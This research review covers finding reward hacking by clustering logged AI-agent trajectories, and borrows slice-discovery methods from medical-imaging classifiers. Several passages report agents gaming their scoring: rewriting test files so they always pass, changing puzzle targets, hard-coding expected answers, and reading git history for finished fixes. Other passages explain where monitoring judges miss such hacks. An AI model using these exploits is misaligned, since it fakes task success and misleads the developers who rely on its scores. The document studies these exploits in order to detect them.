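# Clustering logged trajectories to find where agents earn reward for unintended reasons

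## Unintended reward, logged trajectories and clustering

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task its designers intended. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts until the task ends. It may play a video game or, if a language model drives it, write software by issuing commands to a computer. One way to look for scoring flaws that nobody has described is to collect records of many runs, group similar ones with an algorithm, and have a person read a few from each group. This approach is related to slice discovery, the automatic search for hidden groups of cases on which a machine-learning model, such as a classifier of medical images, makes systematic errors.

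The problem is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. It also mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings.

### Proxy reward, exploits and trajectories

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a small coding task based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, for instance, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. The model receives two files. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py checks what the model writes in the blank. Because the model can edit both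 files, it can also pass without solving the puzzle, either by rewriting the check so that it always reports success or by changing the target to a number it can easily reach.

The *proxy reward* is the score developers use to train or judge an agent. In Countdown-Code, it is 1 if test.py reports success and 0 otherwise. The *true reward* represents what the designers wanted, and here it is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues count a run as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. An *exploit* is a behaviour that produces this kind of mismatch, such as rewriting the test.

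A *trajectory* is the logged record of one run: what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. Some authors call it an episode or a rollout. For agents that work in a computer terminal, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_T, a_T, o_T)$$

where $s_0$ is the task and the starting environment, and each later step adds the agent's reasoning $r$ (not to be confused with reward), a command $a$ and the terminal's output $o$. When the run ends, a checking program computes one number, the reward, from the state in which the agent left the environment. A single step within a trajectory, such as the command that overwrites test.py, is an *action*.

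### Why a score cannot reveal an exploit

Skalse and colleagues give the mismatch a formal definition. Let a policy be a rule for choosing actions, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

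Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This standard is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse. Still, the result means that designers can rarely rule out exploits by inspecting the reward.

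A plot of reward against training time does not help much either. In a typical case, the proxy reward and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. Khalifa and colleagues could plot both because a computer can check arithmetic exactly and with little compute. In most realistic tasks, developers have only the proxy curve, which rises in the same way whether the agent is getting better at the task or at the exploit.

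The curve also doesn't show which exploit a model uses, because every successful hack enters the average as a 1, just as an honest solution does. Two models in Countdown-Code learned different exploits. In greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word, a 7-billion-parameter model hacked in 96.3% of runs, and in practically all of those it disabled the check in test.py. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked in 60.7% of runs by changing the target, and it never modified test.py.

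Closely reading only the high-scoring runs would miss some cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built from programming problems, reports runs in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote expected answers directly into its program but still failed the visible tests because it had included answers for only some of them.

The evidence is therefore in the trajectories, which are long. Li and colleagues assembled 169 runs of AI agents doing machine-learning research, all containing reward hacks. The median run had 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, and the median number of hacking commands was one. Li and colleagues had planted the hacks in 128 of the runs, so the median of one hacking command partly reflects their design, but nobody could read thousands of logs this long in full.

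### What a list of forbidden behaviours misses

An alternative to reading trajectories is to write down what agents must not do and search for it automatically. One detector in EvilGenie flags any change to the test files. It catches an agent that rewrites a test, but misses one that copies the expected answers into its own program without changing the test files. It also flagged Google's Gemini CLI for deleting the test script in six runs where its solution was correct, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a trained habit of cleaning up. A second detector ran extra tests that the agent had never seen. Three Claude Code solutions passed those too, using shortcuts that happened to fit a weak set of test cases.

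Language models can also act as judges, reading a solution or a whole trajectory and deciding whether it contains a hack, and they do considerably better. On EvilGenie's clearly specified problems, two of the seven judges made no errors and three made only one each, though the comparison rested on only 12 confirmed cases. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) pooled public datasets in *RH-Detect* and found that the best of six inexpensive models classified more than 93% of samples correctly. The four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long runs with tool use than on the other material. The long runs also differed in other ways, such as the mix of hacks, so length alone may not explain the drop. Pointing to the exact commands is harder. On the 169 research runs of Li and colleagues, the best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of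 hits and false alarms) of about 65 out of 100.

Judges seem to detect reward hacking better when they can compare trajectories. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, listed 54 kinds of coding exploit and generated trajectories to match. The best model's detection rate was 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it saw several together.

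All of these benchmarks measure detection of exploits that somebody had already described, because their labels require predefined categories. A judge told to look for cheating in general might still recognise something new, but *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case where one did not. On a benchmark of software repairs, some agents had run git log, which lists a project's past changes, and found the finished repair there. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, described such an action as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after Zhong and colleagues gave it the report that explained the exploit. They argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions do not mention, though they do not claim that judges will always miss it. Stronger models have appeared since.

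### From logs to groups

Grouping requires a way to measure similarity, but no description of the exploit. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an image, an action or a whole trajectory, so that similar items lie close together. Zhong and colleagues use an embedding model that turns a short text into 3,072 numbers, which one can think of as coordinates in a 3,072-dimensional space.

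The input to the embedding determines which actions or trajectories count as similar. If the raw text of coding actions is embedded, the groups may simply reflect which software project the agent was working on. Zhong and colleagues therefore first have a language model rewrite each action as two short lines that describe what the agent did and its apparent reason, without file or library names. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a related procedure for whole trajectories, in which a language model describes aspects such as planning and verification in free text before the trajectories are grouped. Any detail that the summary omits can no longer influence the grouping, even if that detail would reveal the exploit.

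A *cluster* is a group of items that lie close together in an embedding. There is no single correct way to draw the boundaries, and two families of algorithm are common in this field.

The k-means algorithm, as scikit-learn's *Clustering* guide explains, needs the number of clusters, $K$, in advance. It represents each cluster by the mean of its members, the centroid, and tries to make the total squared distance from items to their centroids as small as possible:

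$$\sum_i \min_{j \le K} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an item's embedding and $\mu_j$ is a centroid. The program starts with provisional centroids, assigns every item to the nearest one, recomputes the means and repeats until little changes. It puts every item in a cluster, however odd the item is. A few strange runs may get their own cluster, or they may end up in a large cluster of ordinary ones.

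Density-based methods look for crowded regions instead. HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, first measures how isolated each item is by the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It then increases the distances around isolated items so that a stray item cannot connect two clusters. Next it links all the items into a network and cuts the longest links one by one, which splits the network into smaller and smaller pieces. A piece counts as a cluster only if it has a minimum number of members, which the user sets. The algorithm keeps the pieces that persist longest as the cutting proceeds and labels the items outside them "noise". The user does not have to choose the number of clusters, but an exploit that occurs in only four runs cannot form a cluster if the minimum size is five.

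An *outlier* is an item that lies far from a stated reference set. The definition has to include the reference set because the same action can be an outlier relative to one set and part of a cluster in another. Suppose one model has learned to rewrite tests and does so in hundreds of runs, while other models never do. Each rewrite is an outlier relative to the other models' actions, but the rewrites form a dense cluster among the first model's own actions, so a search for isolated points there would miss them. Zhong and colleagues observed this about the actions they were looking for, so they contrast each set of runs with a *comparison group*, a second set from another model or another task. Clustering has the opposite problem when an agent stumbles on an exploit only once, because there is no cluster to find.

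### Reading the map

People cannot visualize embeddings with 3,072 dimensions, so many tools add a two-dimensional map. The most common technique is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It arranges points on a plane so that items with similar embeddings tend to be close together. Its perplexity setting is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have.

t-SNE maps are easy to misread. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that t-SNE expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones, so a cluster's area on the map does not indicate how spread out it is in the original data. Gaps between clusters can also be meaningless. With a low perplexity, 500 points of random noise appear to form distinct clumps.

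*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves part of this warning. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between different items leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. A large enough constant makes all items almost equally far apart, so a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with hardly any separation. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others. In its experiments, distant outliers often landed inside an ordinary cluster. Someone who scans such a map for isolated points may therefore miss the most unusual run.

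A reviewer can still use a map to choose where to start reading, but has to decide from the trajectories whether a group contains an exploit. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives a small example with an agent that decides on access requests. K-means sorted 98 of the agent's answers into a cluster of 58, a cluster of 37 and three clusters of one answer each. A language model labelled the largest "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted". The distances between answers don't show whether that is a sound access policy or a security hole. The user judged it to be the desired behaviour and set the three single answers aside as negligible. Ignoring single answers is reasonable when improving an agent but risky when looking for rare exploits.

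Some cases are borderline even for careful readers. Gabor and colleagues kept a separate category for programs that handle small inputs correctly but return a fixed guess for large ones. They considered these programs undesirable but not blatant hacking. Claude Code produced them on about a fifth of the clearly specified problems.

### Grades of evidence

Studies that group trajectories support stronger or weaker claims depending on what the investigators knew beforehand. A *new finding* is an exploit that nobody had reported before the method surfaced it. It is the most direct evidence that grouping can reveal exploits nobody anticipated, provided that someone confirms the exploit independently, for example by repairing the flaw and scoring the agents again. A *blind rediscovery* is an exploit that was already known, but which the method surfaced without any information about it. The strength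 of this evidence depends on how well the investigators were blinded, because those who know roughly where an exploit lies may choose a revealing comparison group or recognise a suspicious cluster sooner than someone who doesn't.

*Retrospective separation* tests whether clusters or distances match exploits that somebody has already labelled. For example, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) divided model output into 64 clusters and gathered these into 12 groups. The groups associated with hacking contained 98.5% of all hacking tokens (words or pieces of words), and 81.1% of the labelled tokens in those groups were hacking. But the system that produced the embedding had already been trained with hacking labels, and a further set of labels determined which groups counted as associated with hacking. The result therefore shows that the representation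 separates a known behaviour well, but not whether a person without labels would have picked out the right groups.

Labels can influence clustering less visibly, through the choice of settings. When Zhong and colleagues tested HDBSCAN against their own method, they tried many minimum cluster sizes and kept whichever found the known exploit fastest. The best sizes for three different collections of runs were 128, 256 and 2. Someone searching for an unknown exploit would have no way to choose among them, so Zhong and colleagues describe the HDBSCAN results as an upper bound on the algorithm's performance in practice.

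Only new findings and blind rediscoveries, therefore, give direct evidence of whether clustering can find exploits that nobody anticipated. Retrospective tests are most informative when they fail. If runs with a labelled exploit are scattered among ordinary runs, a reviewer without the labels is unlikely to find that exploit through the same clusters.

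## Chest drains in X-rays and the medical origin of slice discovery

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air entering the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax and found that it was far more accurate for patients who already had a drain. They then tested whether clustering could have revealed the problem. Much of the later research on slice discovery starts from this case.

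### A classifier that detected the treatment

The network was trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of model. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split the pneumothorax cases, the AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The share of positive calls that were correct was 90% with a drain and 60% without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier group.

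A patient with a chest drain is already being treated for pneumothorax, so detecting it again is of little use. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal. A hospital or regulator that saw only the overall AUC could have approved the network to find these cases without knowing that it did so poorly. This resembles an exploit because the network earned part of its score by recognising the treatment instead of the disease.

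Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*, in which a dataset contains unlabelled subsets and a model may perform much worse on some of them. Medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A score for the whole label mostly reflects the largest subsets, so the most serious forms of a disease, which are often rare, may have little effect on it.

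One way to look for such subsets is to list them in advance and label the test images by subset. On hip X-rays, this method showed that a network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The method checks only the subsets someone thought to list, and a list of forbidden agent behaviours has the same limitation.

Error auditing, in which a person looks for patterns in a model's mistakes, revealed the drain problem. A radiologist reviewed false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A radiologist labelled the test cases for drains only after this review, and those labels made it possible to calculate the two separate AUCs. This kind of audit depends on expertise, since the auditor has to recognise a drain and know what it implies. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that an auditor may also overlook a rare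 group, even if the model often fails on it.

### Clustering the same X-rays

Clustering came after the audit, as a test of whether an algorithm could have done some of the radiologist's work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take all test images of one class, such as pneumothorax, and represent each by the network's internal activations just before its final output.
2. Run k-means four times, with two, three, four and five clusters.
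3. In each run, consider only clusters of more than 100 images, and select the two whose error rates differ most.
4. From the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centroids lie farthest apart.

The procedure produces one high-error cluster and one low-error cluster for a person to compare. It calculates error rates from the diagnosis labels and does not use the drain labels.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also applied it to MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on MURA had an overall AUC of 0.91, but as with the chest X-rays, its performance varied widely between subgroups that the labels didn't distinguish. Its AUC was 0.98 on images with metal hardware, such as surgical implants, and only 0.76 on images of degenerative joint disease. The table shows how often each known property occurred in the two selected clusters.

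| Class and property | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| MURA abnormal, hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA abnormal, degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The pneumothorax clusters differ so much that a reviewer who compared a few images from each would have a good chance of noticing the drains. Comparison matters because the images in the high-error cluster mostly lack a drain, and a missing object is hard to notice when looking at one cluster alone. The percentages show that most cases in that cluster were untreated, but not how many of all the untreated cases ended up there.

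The MURA clusters hardly differ in hardware or degenerative joint disease, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing about either from them, although the network performed very differently on the two. Degenerative disease has subtle visual features, and the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, so training did little to make the network represent the disease distinctly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this failure clinically minor because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. It is more serious for clustering as a method, because nothing in the output would have shown the reviewer that a large subset was missing.

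Both results come from retrospective separation. The investigators also chose the settings themselves and describe the tuning as coarse. With a cut-off of 100 images, the procedure could not have returned a small group of failures.

### Domino and the search for error slices

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned this kind of search into a formal problem. The input is a trained classifier $h$ and a set of labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The classifier performs worse on certain slices $S^{(1)}, \dots, S^{(k)}$, each of which corresponds to a concept that an expert would recognise. A slice discovery method has to produce functions $\psi^{(1)}, \psi^{(2)}, \dots$ that pick out groups of examples. It succeeds if, for every true slice $u$, there is some function $v$ with

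$$P\big(S^{(u)} = 1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X, Y) = 1\big) > \beta.$$

More than a fraction $\beta$ of the examples in one discovered group must belong to the true slice, but the group does not have to contain the whole slice. This criterion suits a reviewer who will read a few examples from each group, as long as those examples have something in common.

Their method, also called Domino, starts with an embedding from a model such as CLIP, which has learned from pairs of images and captions to place a picture close to a text that describes it. It then fits a mixture model. A mixture model treats each cluster as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, and gives every item a probability of belonging to each cloud. Ordinary mixture models use only the embedding $z_i$. Domino adds the correct label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}_i$, and chooses the clusters that maximise

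$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S^{(j)})\, P(z_i \mid S^{(j)})\, P(y_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}.$$

Here $P(S^{(j)})$ is the share of the data in cluster $j$, and the other factors measure how typical an item's embedding, label and prediction are of that cluster. The program alternates between calculating the probability that each item belongs to each cluster and re-estimating the clusters from those probabilities.

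The number $\gamma$ controls how much weight the clustering gives to errors. If it is zero, the method ignores the labels and predictions and groups images by appearance alone. With a larger $\gamma$, a missed pneumothorax and a correctly detected one tend to end up in different clusters even if the X-rays look alike, because their predictions differ. If $\gamma$ is too large, the images in a cluster may share a type of error but no theme that a person could recognise.

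Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks from a list the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

### How often algorithms recover a planted slice

To measure how well Domino worked, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed classifiers with known weaknesses, so they built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some contained a rare subgroup that made up 1% to 10% of its class. Others contained a misleading correlation, like the one between pneumothorax and drains, or a subgroup with many wrong labels. Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. In the cases built from photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym roughly 35% to 41% of the time, depending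 on the type of slice.

These rates favour the algorithms because the evaluation kept only the discovered group that best matched each planted slice, while a reviewer without the answers would have to work through all the groups. But the rates may also be too harsh, because a trained classifier can have real weaknesses that nobody planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated classifiers whose other errors were random.

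On photographs with a misleading correlation, simply sorting the images by correct label and model prediction beat Domino's mixture model. This sorting puts all false negatives in one group and all false positives in another, which is roughly how the radiologist found the drains. When a single shortcut causes most errors of one type, looking through those errors may be enough, and clustering adds more when several causes are mixed together.

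Newer algorithms do better but still make many mistakes. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and search for a set with both high error and many links among its members. They used 886 public test cases built in the same way and measured precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice. Their method scored higher than Domino on correlations (47% vs. 36%), rare subgroups (61% vs. 53%) and wrong labels (61% vs. 52%). About four or five of the first ten images a reviewer would see are still irrelevant.

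Plain k-means has done much worse in recent comparisons than it did on the chest drains. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four image collections, each with two known error slices. Precision at 10 ranged from 0.05 to 0.21 for k-means and from 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. They suggest k-means fails because it groups images by similarity without any information about errors. Their own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00. It clusters only misclassified images, using a network that predicts named concepts such as "blonde hair" and then bases its decision on them. Someone has to supply the list of concepts, so the method works best when the cause of failure is already on the list.

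The clustering algorithm itself may matter less than the information it receives. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, used k-means and outperformed earlier methods, Domino included, by changing the embedding. They wanted each group to contain errors that are "wrong for the same reason", and defined the reason in terms of the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the error on the test example would change if developers removed the training example and trained again. Two errors have the same cause, in this sense, if the same training examples influence them in the same way. In a simplified case, the similarity of two test images is

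$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \; x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the network's representations of the two images, $p$ and $p'$ its predicted probabilities, and $y$ and $y'$ the correct answers. The score is high only if the images look similar to the network and its errors on them point in the same direction. Information about errors is therefore already part of the embedding when k-means runs.

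The more successful methods all use the correct label for each image in some form. Agent logs contain no label for whether a reward was deserved, so applying these methods to trajectories requires a substitute.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, because a model may be failing on slices the tool missed. Domino found only 36% of planted slices, so an empty result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

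### What people conclude from a slice

A person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and may get it wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran a controlled study of this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and generated 60 groups of images in which it often missed an airplane, train, giraffe, pair of skis or piece of broccoli. Domino produced 20 of the groups, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the remaining 20 were random samples of the network's errors.

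The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at the top 20 images in each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis about which kind of photograph the network handled badly, marked the images that fitted the hypothesis, and rated how hard it had been to come up with one. Three participants saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

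Johnson and colleagues then checked the participants' hypotheses on a wider sample of images. If a participant had written that the network does poorly on broccoli on pizza, for example, the researchers searched the dataset for such photographs and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They required at least 15 matching images per hypothesis and found enough for 136 of the hypotheses.

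Participants' hypotheses were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped considerably compared with random errors, but about a quarter of the hypotheses based on it were still wrong. Someone who reads a handful of unsorted mistakes can apparently spot a real weakness about a third of the time.

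Coherent groups were no more likely than less coherent ones to lead to a correct hypothesis. Among the groups from the two algorithms, the number of images that fitted a participant's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct ($r_s = 0.06$). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the algorithms.

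The likely reason is that these algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of all broccoli and also 30% of broccoli on pizza. An algorithm might group the missed pizza photographs together because they look alike and are all errors. A person who sees only that group will wrongly conclude that pizza is the problem. The remedy is to look for cases that fit the description but did not fail. Several participants asked for something like this when they said they wanted to see the network's results on more images.

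People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. One reviewer's description of a cluster is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it on other data.

Participants spent between 30 and 55 minutes on the whole task, including the instructions, or less than five minutes per group. But photographs of giraffes are much quicker to take in than X-rays or logs of software agents, and none of the participants had to check their own hypotheses.

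### Shortcuts and subgroups in recent medical work

In medical imaging, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest case of clustering leading to a previously unreported shortcut. The study grouped chest X-rays of patients with and without the disease separately, using a mixture model on the classifier's internal representation. It then compared the groups on which the classifier did best and worst.

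For pneumothorax, the comparison again pointed to chest drains. Olesen and colleagues already knew about the drain problem and had drain labels, so they did not rediscover it blind. But the result helped explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women even when both are equally represented in the training data, which had puzzled researchers. In the study's datasets, drains were not equally common in men and women. The difference in AUC was significant when test patients had drains at their natural rates, but not when drains were equally common in both sexes.

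For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they did not suspect any particular feature in advance. While looking through the best and worst groups, they noticed that heart monitor cables seemed more common in some groups than others, so they labelled 100 images from each of four groups to check. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the pattern was reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. We would expect this if the classifier treats cables as a sign of disease, because it would then raise false alarms for healthy lungs with cables and miss diseased lungs without them.

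This comes close to a new finding in the sense used for exploits, and confirming it took only 400 labels. But it is less secure than the drain result, because the team that labelled the cables included no medical experts and did not test whether balancing the cables would remove the performance difference.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied the approach on a larger scale. They trained a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. They then used a simplified version of Domino, which uses the classifier's predictions but not the correct labels, to divide about 22,000 test images into 15 groups. Accuracy across these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. When they divided the same images by recorded properties such as age, sex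 or the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%.

Part of this wider range follows from the method, because the clustering used the classifier's predictions and so put confident positive predictions together. In the worst group, the classifier reported an enlarged heart in almost every image and was right in 61% of cases because 61% of those patients had one. Bissoto and colleagues found no property in the records that accounted for the group.

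The second-worst group was more informative. They repeatedly saw pacemakers in its images, and a small public set of pacemaker labels supported this observation. They then retrained the classifier to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without the disease, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. The gain is modest and rests on 200 labelled test images, but it is a useful check because the retraining used no pacemaker labels.

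Several groups remained unexplained. In one, the classifier detected only 22% of enlarged hearts, and none of the recorded properties was strongly associated with the group. A hospital can still use such a group by sending similar patients to a specialist, but someone looking for a specific flaw can't repair it until an expert finds out what the images have in common.

Written records can help with that. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, gave Domino the radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each image, then searched the reports for words that were unusually common in a high-error group. In one experiment they corrupted labels for X-rays taken from the front. The word "portable" kept appearing, which is a good clue for readers who know that portable machines normally take frontal images.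 The extra data helped most when it directly recorded the feature behind the errors. When the planted weakness was a rare side view, which the technical data records, precision at 10 was 0.91 with that data alone, compared with 0.62 with images alone. With corrupted labels, technical data alone scored 0.36, below the 0.67 that Liu and colleagues obtained without clustering.

### Failures that a model's own features hide

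Several of these methods cluster the internal representation of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that this can hide the cause of a failure. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the diagnosis, such as slight blur or the noise of a particular scanner. If such variation still affects the prediction, it may leave too little trace in the representation for clustering to find.

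Halimi and colleagues therefore used the image signal itself. A Fourier transform breaks an image into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to sharp detail. For each level of fineness, they averaged the strength of the patterns over all directions, which gave a short profile of each image. They compared the shapes of these profiles, ignoring overall brightness and contrast, and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They pooled groups of fewer than ten images as outliers.

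They had trained their classifiers on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on three other collections. In one of these, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.835 overall but 0.645 for the outliers. Dividing the same images by age, sex or viewing angle gave values between 0.824 and 0.863, so the usual subgroup analysis would have missed the problem. The method forms its groups without diagnosis labels.

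In another collection, however, the classifiers did slightly better on the outliers than on average for two of the three conditions. Neither the images' appearance nor the patients' characteristics readily explained the differences. The pool of outliers also combines many small groups, which need not have anything in common. A hospital could use the profiles as a warning that a classifier may be unreliable, but a reviewer who looked at the outliers might not see what was wrong with them.

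Experiments by Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest when the objection applies. On photographs, Domino's precision at 10 was nearly 15 points lower with the classifier's own activations than with embeddings from a separate model. The difference was much smaller when the weakness was a misleading correlation, and for such correlations in chest X-rays the classifier's activations were competitive. A network that relies on chest drains has to represent them somehow, so its activations are a reasonable place to look for this kind of shortcut. The activations are unlikely to reveal something the network has learned to ignore or never learned to recognise, which may be why k-means found the drains but not the degenerative joints.

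An embedding from a separate model also misses some groups. Bissoto and colleagues compared the general CLIP model with a version trained on biomedical images and texts. Both produced groups with similarly large differences in accuracy, but the groups differed. The biomedical version linked four of its 15 groups to lung diseases, while general CLIP linked none. General CLIP found a group of men with a high body mass index that the biomedical version missed. A reviewer who used only one would have had a plausible but incomplete list of weaknesses, so Bissoto and colleagues recommend combining several.

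Another objection, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Metadata*, is that a clinician may see from groups found in an embedding that performance varies, but not what failed or why. Their alternative predicts named properties from each image, such as the patient's age group or the image quality, and corrects these predictions using a small labelled sample. The resulting groups have a known meaning, but someone has to choose the properties beforehand. The method can show that a classifier fails on blurred images if blur is on the list, but it would not have pointed to chest drains before someone thought to include them.

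## Adapting slice discovery to agent trajectories

Slice discovery searches for groups of cases on which a model makes many errors, but the log of a successful exploit records a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the kind of slice they look for in terms of a performance measure $\ell$, such as accuracy, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. A classifier underperforms on slice $S$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 0] - \epsilon.$$

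If $\ell$ is an agent's proxy reward, a group of successful exploits doesn't meet this condition, because its average reward is high. The search would return groups of honest failures instead. Reversing the inequality would return groups that mix exploits with honest successes. If every run scored 1, the two averages are equal for any grouping.

Anyone applying slice discovery to trajectories therefore needs another signal in place of the error label. They also have to decide what to cluster, how to represent it and which runs to include.

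### Substitutes for the error label

The closest substitute is a second measure of the outcome that the agent cannot see while it works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the task description already requires. For a database program, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates is the gap

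$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored on average roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search strategy used with it. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

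Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, arguing that a program that meets the description would pass both sets. Khalifa and colleagues disagree because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Results from Gabor and colleagues support this objection. Across three coding agents and 145 clearly specified problems, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classified two as hacks, three as heuristic guesses and four as legitimate attempts. Each legitimate attempt failed only one hidden test, so the size of the gap may help distinguish these attempts from the others. A gap is best treated as a noisy error label. Reviewers can use it to find a group of similar runs, but a common bug can produce such a group too.

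Where no hidden tests exist, a comparison group can take their place. Zhong and colleagues describe their method as an extension of Domino's idea that looks for behaviour unusually common in one group of runs, instead of errors. This signal weakens if every group uses the exploit equally often. It also picks up harmless differences, such as one model's preference for a particular way of debugging.

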